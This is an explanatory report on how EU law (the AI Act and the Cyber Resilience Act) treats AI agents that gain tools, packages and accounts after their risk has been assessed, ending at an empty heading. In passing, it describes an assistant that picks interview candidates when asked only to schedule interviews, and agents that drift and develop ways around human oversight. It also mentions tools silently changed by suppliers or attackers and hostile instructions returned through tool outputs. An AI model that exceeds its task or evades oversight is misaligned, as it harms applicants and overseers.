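# Risk assessment at release and AI agents that gain tools and accounts in use

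## How an agent can change after its risk has been judged

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools, with little human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, process invoices and manage email. Before releasing an agent, a developer normally assesses what harm it could do, and the law requires this for some uses. The assessment covers the agent as it is at that time. The agent may later gain tools, software packages and accounts that nobody examined. The organisation using the agent may connect them, or the agent may obtain them itself during a task. Suppliers may also change the tools it already has.

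Makers of ordinary products face a mild form of this problem, since a factory owner may rebuild a machine years after buying it. But rebuilding a machine takes effort and leaves visible traces, while connecting an agent to a new service can take a minute.

### What tools, permissions and accounts add to a model

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* reports broad agreement that an agent must take in information from its surroundings and act on it in ways that may affect them, and describes the Commission's regulatory thinking as preliminary. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, give a fuller description with five traits. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks and orders them, calls outside software, takes intermediate steps without approval for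 each, changes things outside itself (for instance, by sending an email or writing a file), and adjusts its plan based on the results. They regard calling outside software as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

A language model on its own produces text. To make an agent, a developer surrounds the model with a program that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the harness. The harness repeatedly gathers context for the model, carries out the action the model requests, and returns the outcome so that the model can choose the next action. A tool is any software that the agent can call through the harness to read information or to act, such as a search service, a database or a payment service. Permissions limit what the agent may do through a tool, for example by letting it read a mailbox but not send from it. An account gives the agent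 a standing identity with an outside service, often with stored data and sometimes a means of payment.

In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public tools by what they let an agent do. All the tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading open standard for connecting agents to tools. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Stein measured use by downloads, which count installations rather than calls, so the figures may partly reflect what developers were trying out. Still, it is clear enough that agents increasingly come with tools that can change things outside them.

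The same model poses different risks when it has access to a calendar than when it has access to a bank account. If it misreads an instruction while it has only the calendar, it can book a meeting on the wrong day, which a colleague can fix. With access to the bank account, the same mistake can send money to a stranger. According to Stein, the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly argues that how close a system comes to the limit of its capabilities depends partly on its affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world.

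*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the agent runs, and P the authority and privileges it holds. Security risk arises when P exceeds the minimum that the task requires and the excess passes through the tools in T, particularly when untrusted input influences the agent. Tests of M alone do not examine T, E or P, all of which can change while M stays the same.

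A list of an agent's tools can be a misleading guide to T and P. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login details, or through a tool that runs code and holds an access token. Two agents with different lists may therefore reach the same files. Broad categories are not much help either. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for scoring agents that companies build for their own use, places a typical tool-using agent in its high-risk tier, mainly because of the agent's reach into other systems and the paths by which data can leave. Both the agent with the calendar and the agent with the bank account would fit that profile, which is a reason to score each agent with the tools it actually has.

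Responsibility for the four terms is usually divided between providers and deployers. A provider develops and supplies a model or system. The model provider supplies M, and the system provider, which may be a different company, builds the agent around it. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, and it often connects further tools and accounts. One company can fill all of these roles. When the roles are split, the people who tested the model may never learn what a deployer has connected to it, and the deployer may never have seen the tests.

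### What a risk judgment covers, and why product law fixes it at release

To judge a system's risk at release, the provider usually states its purpose, tests its capabilities, describes its safeguards, such as limits on permissions or points at which a person must approve an action, and sets conditions of use, such as who may operate it and on what data. These parts depend on one another. Nannini and colleagues cite a draft European cybersecurity standard in which an email agent needs the right to read messages but not to send or delete them. Judging that agent low-risk relies as much on its inability to send or delete messages as on the quality of the model.

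Product law ties the judgment of risk to a date. Under EU rules, a manufacturer or importer places each individual product on the market only once, and according to European Commission guidance, the date on which that happens decides which requirements the product must meet. Until then, the manufacturer controls the design and can still hold the product back. Afterwards, buyers and sellers need to know that a lawful product will not become unlawful because the rules change, and inspectors need fixed requirements to check it against. This works well for a product like a kettle, which stays the same after it leaves the factory. But the rule has never been absolute, and Recital 128 of the AI Act extends to AI the older principle that some later changes turn a product into a new one, which needs a new assessment.

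Deciding whether a later change matters requires knowing what the first risk judgment covered. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes the first assessment as a reference point and compares later changes with an "assessed baseline". Here, that term means the record of purpose, tools, permissions and behaviour on which a risk judgment rests. The provider partly chooses how much goes into that record. A provider that examines a wide range of uses at the start does more work then, but fewer later changes will count as unforeseen. CERRE calls this choice strategic because it determines how the burden of reassessment falls on companies further down the chain.

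Many agents have no such record. CERRE observes that general-purpose systems generally lack a first assessment that defines an intended purpose, so there is little to compare a change with. Nannini and colleagues propose that providers of agents make their own record by taking versioned snapshots, at set intervals, of the tools an agent can call, the contents of its memory and the policies that bind it. Providers would also continuously monitor the agent's behaviour against this baseline. Nannini and colleagues reason that because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run anyway, a provider without a record of the agent's earlier state cannot tell ordinary variation from a real shift.

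### Three routes of change

The most familiar way an agent changes is that its deployer connects it to a database, an application or an account. Somebody in the organisation decides to do this, and the decision may be recorded in a settings page or a purchase order. That person may not think of it as a change to the system's risk, since to an office manager, for example, it may seem as routine as installing a printer.

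The agent can also extend itself during a task by finding a tool, installing a package, writing a script or registering with a website, but only if it already has a general-purpose tool. Stein separates narrow tools, which give access to one constrained environment (such as a tool that only transfers a cryptocurrency), from general ones, such as control of a web browser or the ability to run arbitrary code. Whoever approves a general tool therefore approves a range of later actions that nobody has listed. Agents already help to write tools on a large scale. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. These figures measure help given to human developers, however, so they are weak evidence of how often agents equip themselves unasked.

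In the third route, a remote tool changes but keeps its name. Many tools run on their suppliers' computers, where a supplier can alter them without touching anything the deployer owns. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, explains that the software connecting an agent to its tools typically does not recheck a tool's full definition once the user has approved it, so the user may not be asked to approve the changed tool if its name stays the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that a series of small changes, none of them alarming, can turn a harmless tool into a harmful one.

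Both of those works concern attackers, but ordinary product updates have the same effect and are common. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* followed 2,517 connectors, the bundles of tools that link the two assistants to outside applications, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. It found that 931 of them, or 37%, changed. PromptArmor sells monitoring of such changes and has an interest in a high count, and the total includes edits as slight as a reworded description, so the figures for added write access are more useful. Twenty-one connectors that could only read data gained tools that create, edit or delete it, and twelve individual tools went from read-only to able to write. Those twenty-one connectors are fewer than one in a hundred of the total, which is a small share for any single deployer but adds up across all the organisations that use them. PromptArmor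 reports that users were rarely notified or asked again for consent.

### An office assistant and four changes

Suppose that a software company builds an office assistant on another company's language model. The assistant can manage a calendar, search the customer's documents and draft emails, which a person then reads and sends. It works in an online workspace where it can run code to convert and sort files. The company judges the risk to be low, because mistakes stay inside the office, people can see them, and most are easy to undo. An employer with a few hundred staff buys the assistant. Four things then happen:

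1. The employer connects a database of job applicants.
2. The agent installs a software package.
3. The agent opens an account with an outside service.
4. A connected tool starts doing more than it did when the employer approved it.

Change 1 affects who bears the consequences of the assistant's mistakes, although the model and its code stay the same. If someone in the personnel department asks for a summary of two hundred applications, the assistant might leave out a qualification or list the candidates in an order that a busy reader takes for a ranking. The applicants are outside the office and cannot see or correct the error. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a company gives all its employees a general assistant and personnel staff start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. In that case, the use changes without anyone connecting the assistant to anything new.

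With change 2, code written by a stranger starts to run with whatever rights the workspace has. The agent may have had a sensible reason to add the package, such as needing to open an old file format, and the package may do only that. It may also contain a security flaw or hidden malicious code. Less obviously, even a sound package can give the agent an ability that the first judgment assumed it did not have. If the package can send email, the agent can reach recipients without going through the person who was meant to read each draft.

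An account that an agent opens, as in change 3, tends to outlast the task, and switching the agent off would not close it. For example, an agent might register with a transcription service to write up a recorded meeting. The recording is then stored on another company's computers under terms that no employee has read. The agent has also stored the account's password somewhere, and a free trial may turn into a paid subscription.

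Change 4 can happen without any action by the employer or the agent. During PromptArmor's six weeks, the connector for Dropbox, a file-storage service, went from 8 tools to 24. The number that could write rose from three to ten, and four were marked as destructive, up from none. An employer that approved such a connector so that its assistant could find files might later have an assistant that can delete them. Even an improvement to one system can harm another that depends on it. In a hospital example from CERRE, the supplier of a program that rates patients' surgical risk recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A separate ward alarm that uses those ratings may then perform worse, although nobody has changed the alarm.

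None of the four changes necessarily raises the risk. The package may be harmless, and the applicant database may contain only interview times. Connectors also change too often for assessors to re-examine the whole system each time. So for each change, they have to check whether the original judgment still holds, given what it was based on.

These changes may also go unnoticed. The employer makes change 1, but the company that judged the risk may not know about it. Changes 2 and 3 may appear in a log that nobody reads. The supplier of the tool knows about change 4 but may regard it as a routine update. An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) suggests that requiring human approval is only a partial remedy. Participants who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests from agents (55%). With a chronological log of the relevant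 facts, they approved 39. With a display of the same facts designed to bring out the consequences, they approved 29 (24%), though the difference between the log and that display could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 92% with the conventional prompt to 86% with the fullest display.

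## How the EU classifies an agent by its intended purpose

Among lawful AI systems, the AI Act regulates those it classifies as high-risk most strictly. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate and robust. Before release, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. Whether the office assistant is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider says it is for. If an employer connects a database of job applicants (change 1), the assistant may therefore become high-risk without any change to its code, or its class may stay the same.

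### From the provider's description to a legal class

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The wording of a sales page can therefore affect which duties apply. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system has to plan for such misuse. But misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so a system does not become high-risk merely because its provider can foresee it.

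Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk class. The first, Article 6(1), covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. An office assistant does not enter the class this way. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarifies that software used only for convenience, efficiency or non-safety aspects of user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

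Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system can operate in one of these areas without being high-risk, because only the listed uses count, and other uses are excluded unless the Commission formally amends the list. The employment uses include recruiting or selecting people, for example by filtering applications or evaluating candidates.

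The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission interprets these provisions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to use the guidelines as a starting point, so a provider that departs from them will need to document its reasons.

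The Commission considers that human involvement does not change a system's class, because it does not change the system's intended purpose. If the provider had sold the office assistant for choosing job candidates, it would have been high-risk even though a person reads each draft email before sending it. The provider must classify the system before release, and the law firm Arthur Cox notes that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

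### Exceptions for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a system out of the high-risk class even though its purpose appears in Annex III. The provider must intend the system to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text;
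- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human judgment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

The European Commission reads these exceptions narrowly, and they all depend on whether the system materially influences a decision. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a procedural task, but software that ranks the applications, or labels documents as more or less useful, makes a value judgment and stays in the high-risk class. The Commission also counts a system as preparatory if it shows an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim, but not if it recommends what to do about the claim.

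None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. In one of the Commission's examples, software looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It might otherwise have qualified as a check on past decisions, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

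The provider itself decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. CERRE points out that Article 80 gives authorities a procedure for correcting a wrong classification. But that check comes after release and depends on an authority choosing to examine the system.

### General-purpose and linked agents in the draft guidelines

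Providers sell many agents as help with almost any office task. If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats the high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The Commission thus rejects a narrow reading of Article 3(12), under which such agents would escape Annex III as long as no sales page mentioned recruitment. Foreseeable misuse still does not affect a system's class, but the foreseeability of a use matters when the provider has left the purpose open.

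Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help if the provider's other materials promote them. Suppose the office assistant's terms forbid its use in recruitment, but a demonstration video shows it comparing three CVs. On the Commission's reading, the assistant would be high-risk. To avoid this classification, the provider would have to describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials. The test concerns only these descriptions, and the Commission does not mention any need to block the excluded use technically.

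A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing the work among several agents. One agent might extract qualifications from CVs, another match them to a job description, and a third rank the interview list. The extraction alone could count as a procedural task. But if the agents' joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as one system, and the exceptions no longer apply to the individual agents. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft as excluding only components that are genuinely separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work, and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose.

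The draft is inconsistent about the scope of this rule. In its main statement, the Commission applies the rule to agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as those actions together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. A later passage omits that condition and denies the exceptions to any system that belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would deny the exceptions to every component of an agent with an Annex III purpose, however minor the component's task. The passage is probably loosely worded, since it seems meant to repeat the main rule.

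The final guidelines may correct it. The Commission first asked for comments by 23 June 2026, then extended the deadline to 23 July. According to Secure Privacy, it promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published it. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25, which governs who is responsible after a system changes hands or changes purpose.

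### When the high-risk rules begin to apply

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Those for Annex III uses, including recruitment, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for the product-safety route a year later. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Article 25 is also postponed, so an employer cannot become a provider under it before December 2027. The standards are still late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A provider that follows such standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

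If a provider has lawfully released at least one unit of a given type and model before these dates, it can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An office assistant released in 2026 could therefore be exempt from those requirements for years, even if the Commission's broad reading would class it as high-risk. The length of the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change in design. Recital 177 of the AI Act treats that phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", the Act's test for later changes to high-risk systems.

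### Connecting the applicant database

Suppose the rules are in force and the software company has consistently said that its assistant is for calendars, document search and email, and not for recruitment. The assistant is not high-risk when the employer buys it, but the employer then connects it to the applicant database.

Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems. Article 25(1)(b) separately covers modifications to systems that are already high-risk. Connecting the assistant to the database does not by itself trigger the rule in Article 25(1)(c). If the employer uses the database only to put agreed interview times into calendars, the assistant is still doing what its provider intended.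 CERRE describes three situations that go further than this, all involving a general-purpose AI system that its provider did not release as high-risk.

The clearest case is a purpose-built recruiting tool. In CERRE's example, a company licenses the general system and builds a program around it that takes a job description and a batch of CVs, inserts them into a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. By giving the system a purpose listed in Annex III, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the underlying system has not changed. The same would happen if the employer's technical staff wrote a prompt that made the office assistant rank every applicant, and the employer gave the assistant with that prompt to the personnel department as its selection tool.

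That employer, with a few hundred staff, would then have to carry out a conformity assessment of software it did not build. It could do so without an outside body, because only biometric systems under Annex III currently need one, but it would need information from the software company. Article 25(2), as amended by the European Union in July, requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, as the software company in this example has consistently done. The employer would take on a provider's duties without a right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to fulfil them.

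Article 25(4) might also help the employer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This duty has no exemption for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. CERRE finds it unclear whether a company that Article 25(2) releases from cooperating could still have to cooperate under Article 25(4).

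Casual use by staff is harder to classify. CERRE gives the example of personnel staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates, but still do the screening and ranking themselves. It considers it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to trigger Article 25(1)(c). It raises the same doubt about university teachers who might use an assistant to write sample solutions and then mark students' answers against them by hand.

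The Commission's account of the exceptions gives a partial answer. A tool that finds the degree certificate in each file does preparatory work, whereas one that compares candidates' suitability evaluates them and probably profiles them too. A summary falls somewhere between, because the assistant has to choose what to leave out. The same employee could ask the assistant to search in one request and compare in the next.

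The definition of intended purpose raises a further difficulty because it depends on what a provider has put in its documents and sales material. An employer that builds a recruiting tool will usually leave some written record of its purpose, but employees who paste CVs into an assistant write no instructions or sales material, and their employer may not know they are doing it. If such use is enough to change the purpose, many ordinary employers will become providers of high-risk systems, which CERRE warns would undermine the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. If it is not enough, an applicant may lose an interview because of a faulty comparison by an assistant that no provider tested for that use. An employer should probably count as a provider only if it organises or knowingly accepts the comparisons, since it can then stop them or meet the duties.

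### When the agent itself enters recruitment

In CERRE's remaining situation, the provider of a general system adds planning and the ability to use external tools, and a company connects the system to its internal information systems. The agent may then do work that contributes to a high-risk purpose, although nobody deployed it for that. For example, a manager might ask the office assistant to schedule interviews in the week's eight slots for a job in the accounts department. The database holds two hundred applications and nobody has drawn up a shortlist, so the assistant reads the applications, picks eight people and sends the manager a full calendar.

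The assistant has selected candidates, which is an Annex III use, but the software company sold it for scheduling and other office tasks, and the manager asked for scheduling. CERRE argues that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The provision assigns responsibility to whoever modified the purpose, and in this example nobody decided to modify it. The software company could have made the assistant ask for a shortlist first, and the employer could have restricted what the assistant could read. CERRE leaves open how to divide responsibility between the provider and the operator, and asks the Commission for guidance.

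The Commission's broad reading of intended purpose avoids this problem for many agents. If the software company had presented its assistant as help with any office task, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, recruitment would have been part of its intended purpose from the start. The company would then have been the provider of a high-risk system since release, and no one would need to ask who changed the purpose when the assistant picked eight candidates. CERRE's situations begin with a general system that its provider did not place on the market as high-risk. On the Commission's reading, a provider can lawfully do this only if it has properly excluded high-risk uses.

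A serious drawback of this solution is that nearly every general agent might count as high-risk. An agent that can read and compare documents can compare CVs, mark essays or assess claims for public benefits. A provider that sold it for general use would have to meet the high-risk requirements for purposes it never designed the agent for, and it is hard to see how it could test accuracy and bias for all of them. The European Commission describes Annex III as covering a limited set of uses so that most systems in its eight areas avoid unnecessary burdens. If most general assistants were high-risk, the classification would also give authorities little help in deciding which ones to inspect. Companies that sell such assistants, including Microsoft, would benefit from this objection, but it follows from the Act's aim of reserving strict duties for riskier uses.

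Providers can avoid the cost by excluding high-risk uses in all their materials, and many will probably do so. That would bring back the problem CERRE identified. The assistant that fills eight interview slots would be acting outside its intended purpose, though no person would have changed that purpose. Foreseeable misuse does not fit the case well either, since the manager used the assistant as its provider intended. The exclusion would also leave the assistant as able to select candidates as before. An applicant would face the same risk from it as from an identical assistant advertised for every office task, but only the second would have gone through a conformity assessment.

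The original provider may also never learn of the new use. CERRE finds that the Act does not directly require a company that changes a system's purpose to tell the original provider. The software company could therefore keep describing its assistant as a low-risk scheduling tool while the employer uses it to choose whom to interview.

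## When a new tool counts as a substantial modification in EU law

When an assistant is high-risk from the start, for example because it helps choose job candidates, its provider completes a conformity assessment before release. If the assistant later gains a tool, that assessment remains valid under the AI Act unless the tool amounts to a "substantial modification". In that case, the assistant counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment.

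### The conditions in Article 3(23)

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is a change to an AI system that is already on the market or in service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose that the provider assessed.

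The provider's assessment covers any tool it adds before release. After release, a new tool can be a substantial modification only if it counts as a change to the system rather than to its surroundings. The definition does not mention tools, but CERRE's examples of changes that may affect compliance include added functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously. CERRE also lists new data sources and revised system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives) among the changes that could alter a system's risks. On this view, an assistant can be substantially modified even if its model stays the same.

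Whether a change counts as foreseen depends on the provider's own earlier work. If the provider tested its assistant with a particular calendar connector and covered it in the assessment, an employer that later switches the connector on does not substantially modify the assistant. If the provider never considered that connector, switching it on might be a substantial modification.

Article 3(23) does not specify how large an effect on compliance has to be. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader. As quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026), it calls for a new assessment whenever a change, such as a new operating system, "may affect" compliance. This matters for tools because a provider that has not yet tested a new tool usually knows only that it may affect compliance. A recital cannot override an article, but a cautious provider would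 investigate before relying on its old assessment.

A change of purpose alone counts as a substantial modification, even if it makes the system less risky. CERRE assumes that this includes moving a system from one Annex III use to another, but finds it harder to judge cases where a system's role expands within a single use. It gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs and then uses it for every vacancy in the company. The software and the kind of data stay the same, but the system now affects people whose applications may look quite different from those in the original tests.

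### The duty to assess again, and the exception for learning systems

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using the system. The original provider carries out the assessment if it made the change. If a deployer or another third party made the change and the system is still high-risk, Article 25(1)(b) makes that party the provider. An employer that connects an unforeseen tool could therefore take on the same duties as one that turns an ordinary assistant into a recruiting product.

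Some AI systems continue to learn after release, for instance by adjusting to users' feedback. Without an exception, each adjustment might require a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system and its performance are therefore not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of that risk assessment.

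Gaining a tool is not learning in this sense, so an assistant's provider would have to rely on the general condition in Article 3(23) and show that it had foreseen or planned the tool. Regulators in other fields have more detailed ways to approve changes in advance, and the AI Act's exception resembles them only in outline.

### The older product test and the Cyber Resilience Act

The Commission's Blue Guide, its non-binding manual on EU product law, has an older three-part test for software, which Nannini and colleagues set out:

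1. The update modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

Whoever makes a substantial modification to a product becomes its manufacturer. The Blue Guide treats updates that do not affect compliance as maintenance. According to CERRE, even after a substantial modification, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the change does not affect.

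The AI Act's test differs from the Blue Guide's in two ways that matter for agents. First, a new purpose is enough under Article 3(23), whereas the Blue Guide also requires a new hazard or a higher risk. Second, Article 3(23) has no equivalent of the third part of the Blue Guide's test, which requires that the modified product be made available. Nannini and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone has made a product available again when an agent's behaviour changes at a customer that already has it. This doubt does not arise under Articles 3(23) and 43(4), because they apply to a system that is already in use.

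The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected hardware and software, defines substantial modification in a very similar way. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems. The definition, which Springlex's *Article 26 Guidance* reproduces, covers a change that affects compliance with the security requirements or modifies the assessed purpose. Unlike the AI Act's definition, it does not require that the manufacturer failed to foresee the change. The difference is smaller in practice, since CERRE reports that the Commission, in its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, asked whether an update brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate.

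The Commission adopted its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the text is non-binding and contains 67 practical examples. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that, under the guidance, whether a software update is a substantial modification depends on whether it introduces new ways to attack the product, or changes the product's risks or the harm that a known attack could do. A security update that adds no new risk and does not change the product's purpose is not a substantial modification, even if it involves major technical changes. The amount of rewritten code is therefore a poor guide, and a very small technical change, such as giving an agent permission to delete files, could count as one.

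EU law treats new features less favourably than security fixes. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), new features typically give attackers more to target, for instance when an application gains an input field and the manufacturer has to check what people enter. An agent's tool is often this kind of input, because the text it returns goes to the model and may contain hostile instructions. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, gives the example of an update that adds remote connectivity to a device. Connecting an agent to an outside service is a very similar change.

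The Cyber Resilience Act probably would not cover the office assistant itself. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software running remotely, which users only access, regularly falls outside the Act. The Act would cover a coding agent that developers install on their own computers. Orrick also notes that the Commission may address the overlap with the AI Act in later guidance.

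The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published them. CERRE, writing in June 2026, wants the guidelines to combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not count. It suggests borrowing the method of the cybersecurity guidance but does not suggest copying the thresholds, because the AI Act also protects people against harms such as discrimination, which can increase even if attackers gain no new way to attack the system.

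### Adaptation, learning and drift

To apply Article 3(23) to agents, Nannini and colleagues distinguish three classes of change in an agent's behaviour during use. One class, anticipated adaptation, includes choosing a tool from a documented catalogue, learning from earlier messages in the same session, and retrieving documents to help answer a question. Such behaviour is part of the agent's normal operation, and not a substantial modification, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks.

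Continued learning, in which an agent updates its model from data it encounters in use, may count as a substantial modification unless the provider foresaw and tested it. This exception broadly matches the one in Article 43(4).

Nannini and colleagues call the remaining class emergent behavioural drift. An agent might discover a new way to use its tools, accumulate memories that gradually change how it works, or combine permitted tools to do something outside its documented uses. It might also develop ways around human oversight. This can happen even if the model and the list of tools have not changed since the provider assessed them.

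These classes describe how an agent uses what it already has. When an employer adds a connector from outside the catalogue, that is an ordinary change to the system, and Article 3(23) applies to it directly. The same is true when a supplier expands a remote tool, if the tool is part of the system at all.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market if its drift is untraceable. They reason that a provider that cannot detect when an agent's behaviour leaves the assessed range cannot show that it meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring. They describe these requirements as already binding, which is wrong as of December 2026 because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

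Once the rules apply, the argument will be convincing on monitoring. Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate whether its system continues to comply, which it cannot do if it cannot see changes in the system's behaviour. The argument is weaker on accuracy and robustness, because an agent may remain accurate and robust even if its provider cannot detect drift.

Much also depends on what "untraceable" means. Suppose a recruitment assistant logs every tool it calls. The log would show whether it had started to send email, but not whether its summaries had gradually become less favourable to people with career breaks. To detect that, the provider would have to run the same applications through the assistant at intervals and compare the results. Nannini and colleagues think logs, versioned records and automated monitoring could provide a minimum level of compliance. But they state in a footnote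 that no published infrastructure exists for demonstrating conformity when several agents work together and their behaviour drifts. If that is right, the conclusion would keep nearly every high-risk multi-agent system off the market, including well-monitored ones. It is more persuasive as an argument against selling agents without adequate records than as an argument for a general ban.

### The four changes in a recruitment assistant

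Suppose the software company also sells a version of its office assistant for recruitment. This version summarises and compares applications from outside candidates, arranges interviews and drafts letters that a person reads and sends. The company has completed a conformity assessment covering these functions and the online workspace. The high-risk rules apply, and the same four changes occur.

If the company's instructions tell employers to connect their applicant databases, change 1 is not a modification. The same connection might bring the ordinary assistant into the high-risk class, but it is routine for this version. Connecting a different database could lead to a different result. In an example from CERRE, a retailer uses a system for ranking outside applicants to evaluate its own staff for promotion. It feeds the system performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor did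 not use to train or validate it, and adds a function that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. An employer that did the same with the recruitment assistant would become its provider.

Whether change 2 is a substantial modification depends on the package. If the company tested the assistant with a list of approved packages, installing one of them is foreseen. An unlisted package for opening old files may do no harm, or it may scramble the dates in a CV and make the comparisons less accurate. Adding a package that sends email is more clearly a substantial modification, because it weakens human oversight even if the assistant never uses the package. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) take a similar view of changes to software libraries. They say the provider must keep these changes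 traceable in the technical documentation, but needs a new assessment only if their effects meet the test.

Change 3 fits the definition badly, because opening an account with a transcription service leaves the assistant's own software the same. Sending a recorded interview there raises data protection questions, but it may not affect any of the high-risk requirements. How the assistant uses an account matters more than opening it. If it opened an account with a service that scores candidates and used the scores in its comparisons, the scores would affect its accuracy and perhaps its bias, and the service would in effect have become a component of the system.

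In change 4, a file-storage connector gains the ability to delete files. If the employer stores applications there, the assistant could now remove a candidate from consideration by deleting an application, and no person reviews deletions as they do letters. This would probably be a substantial modification if the company had included the connector in the assessed system without foreseeing the new function. If the employer had added the connector, it is less clear that the system has changed. CERRE leaves the same problem unresolved in its hospital example, where an update to one program harms a ward alarm that relies on it. The supplier planned the update in advance, so it is not a substantial modification of the program, and the alarm has not changed. Only the combination is riskier, and neither supplier assessed it.

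### Changes without a clear date

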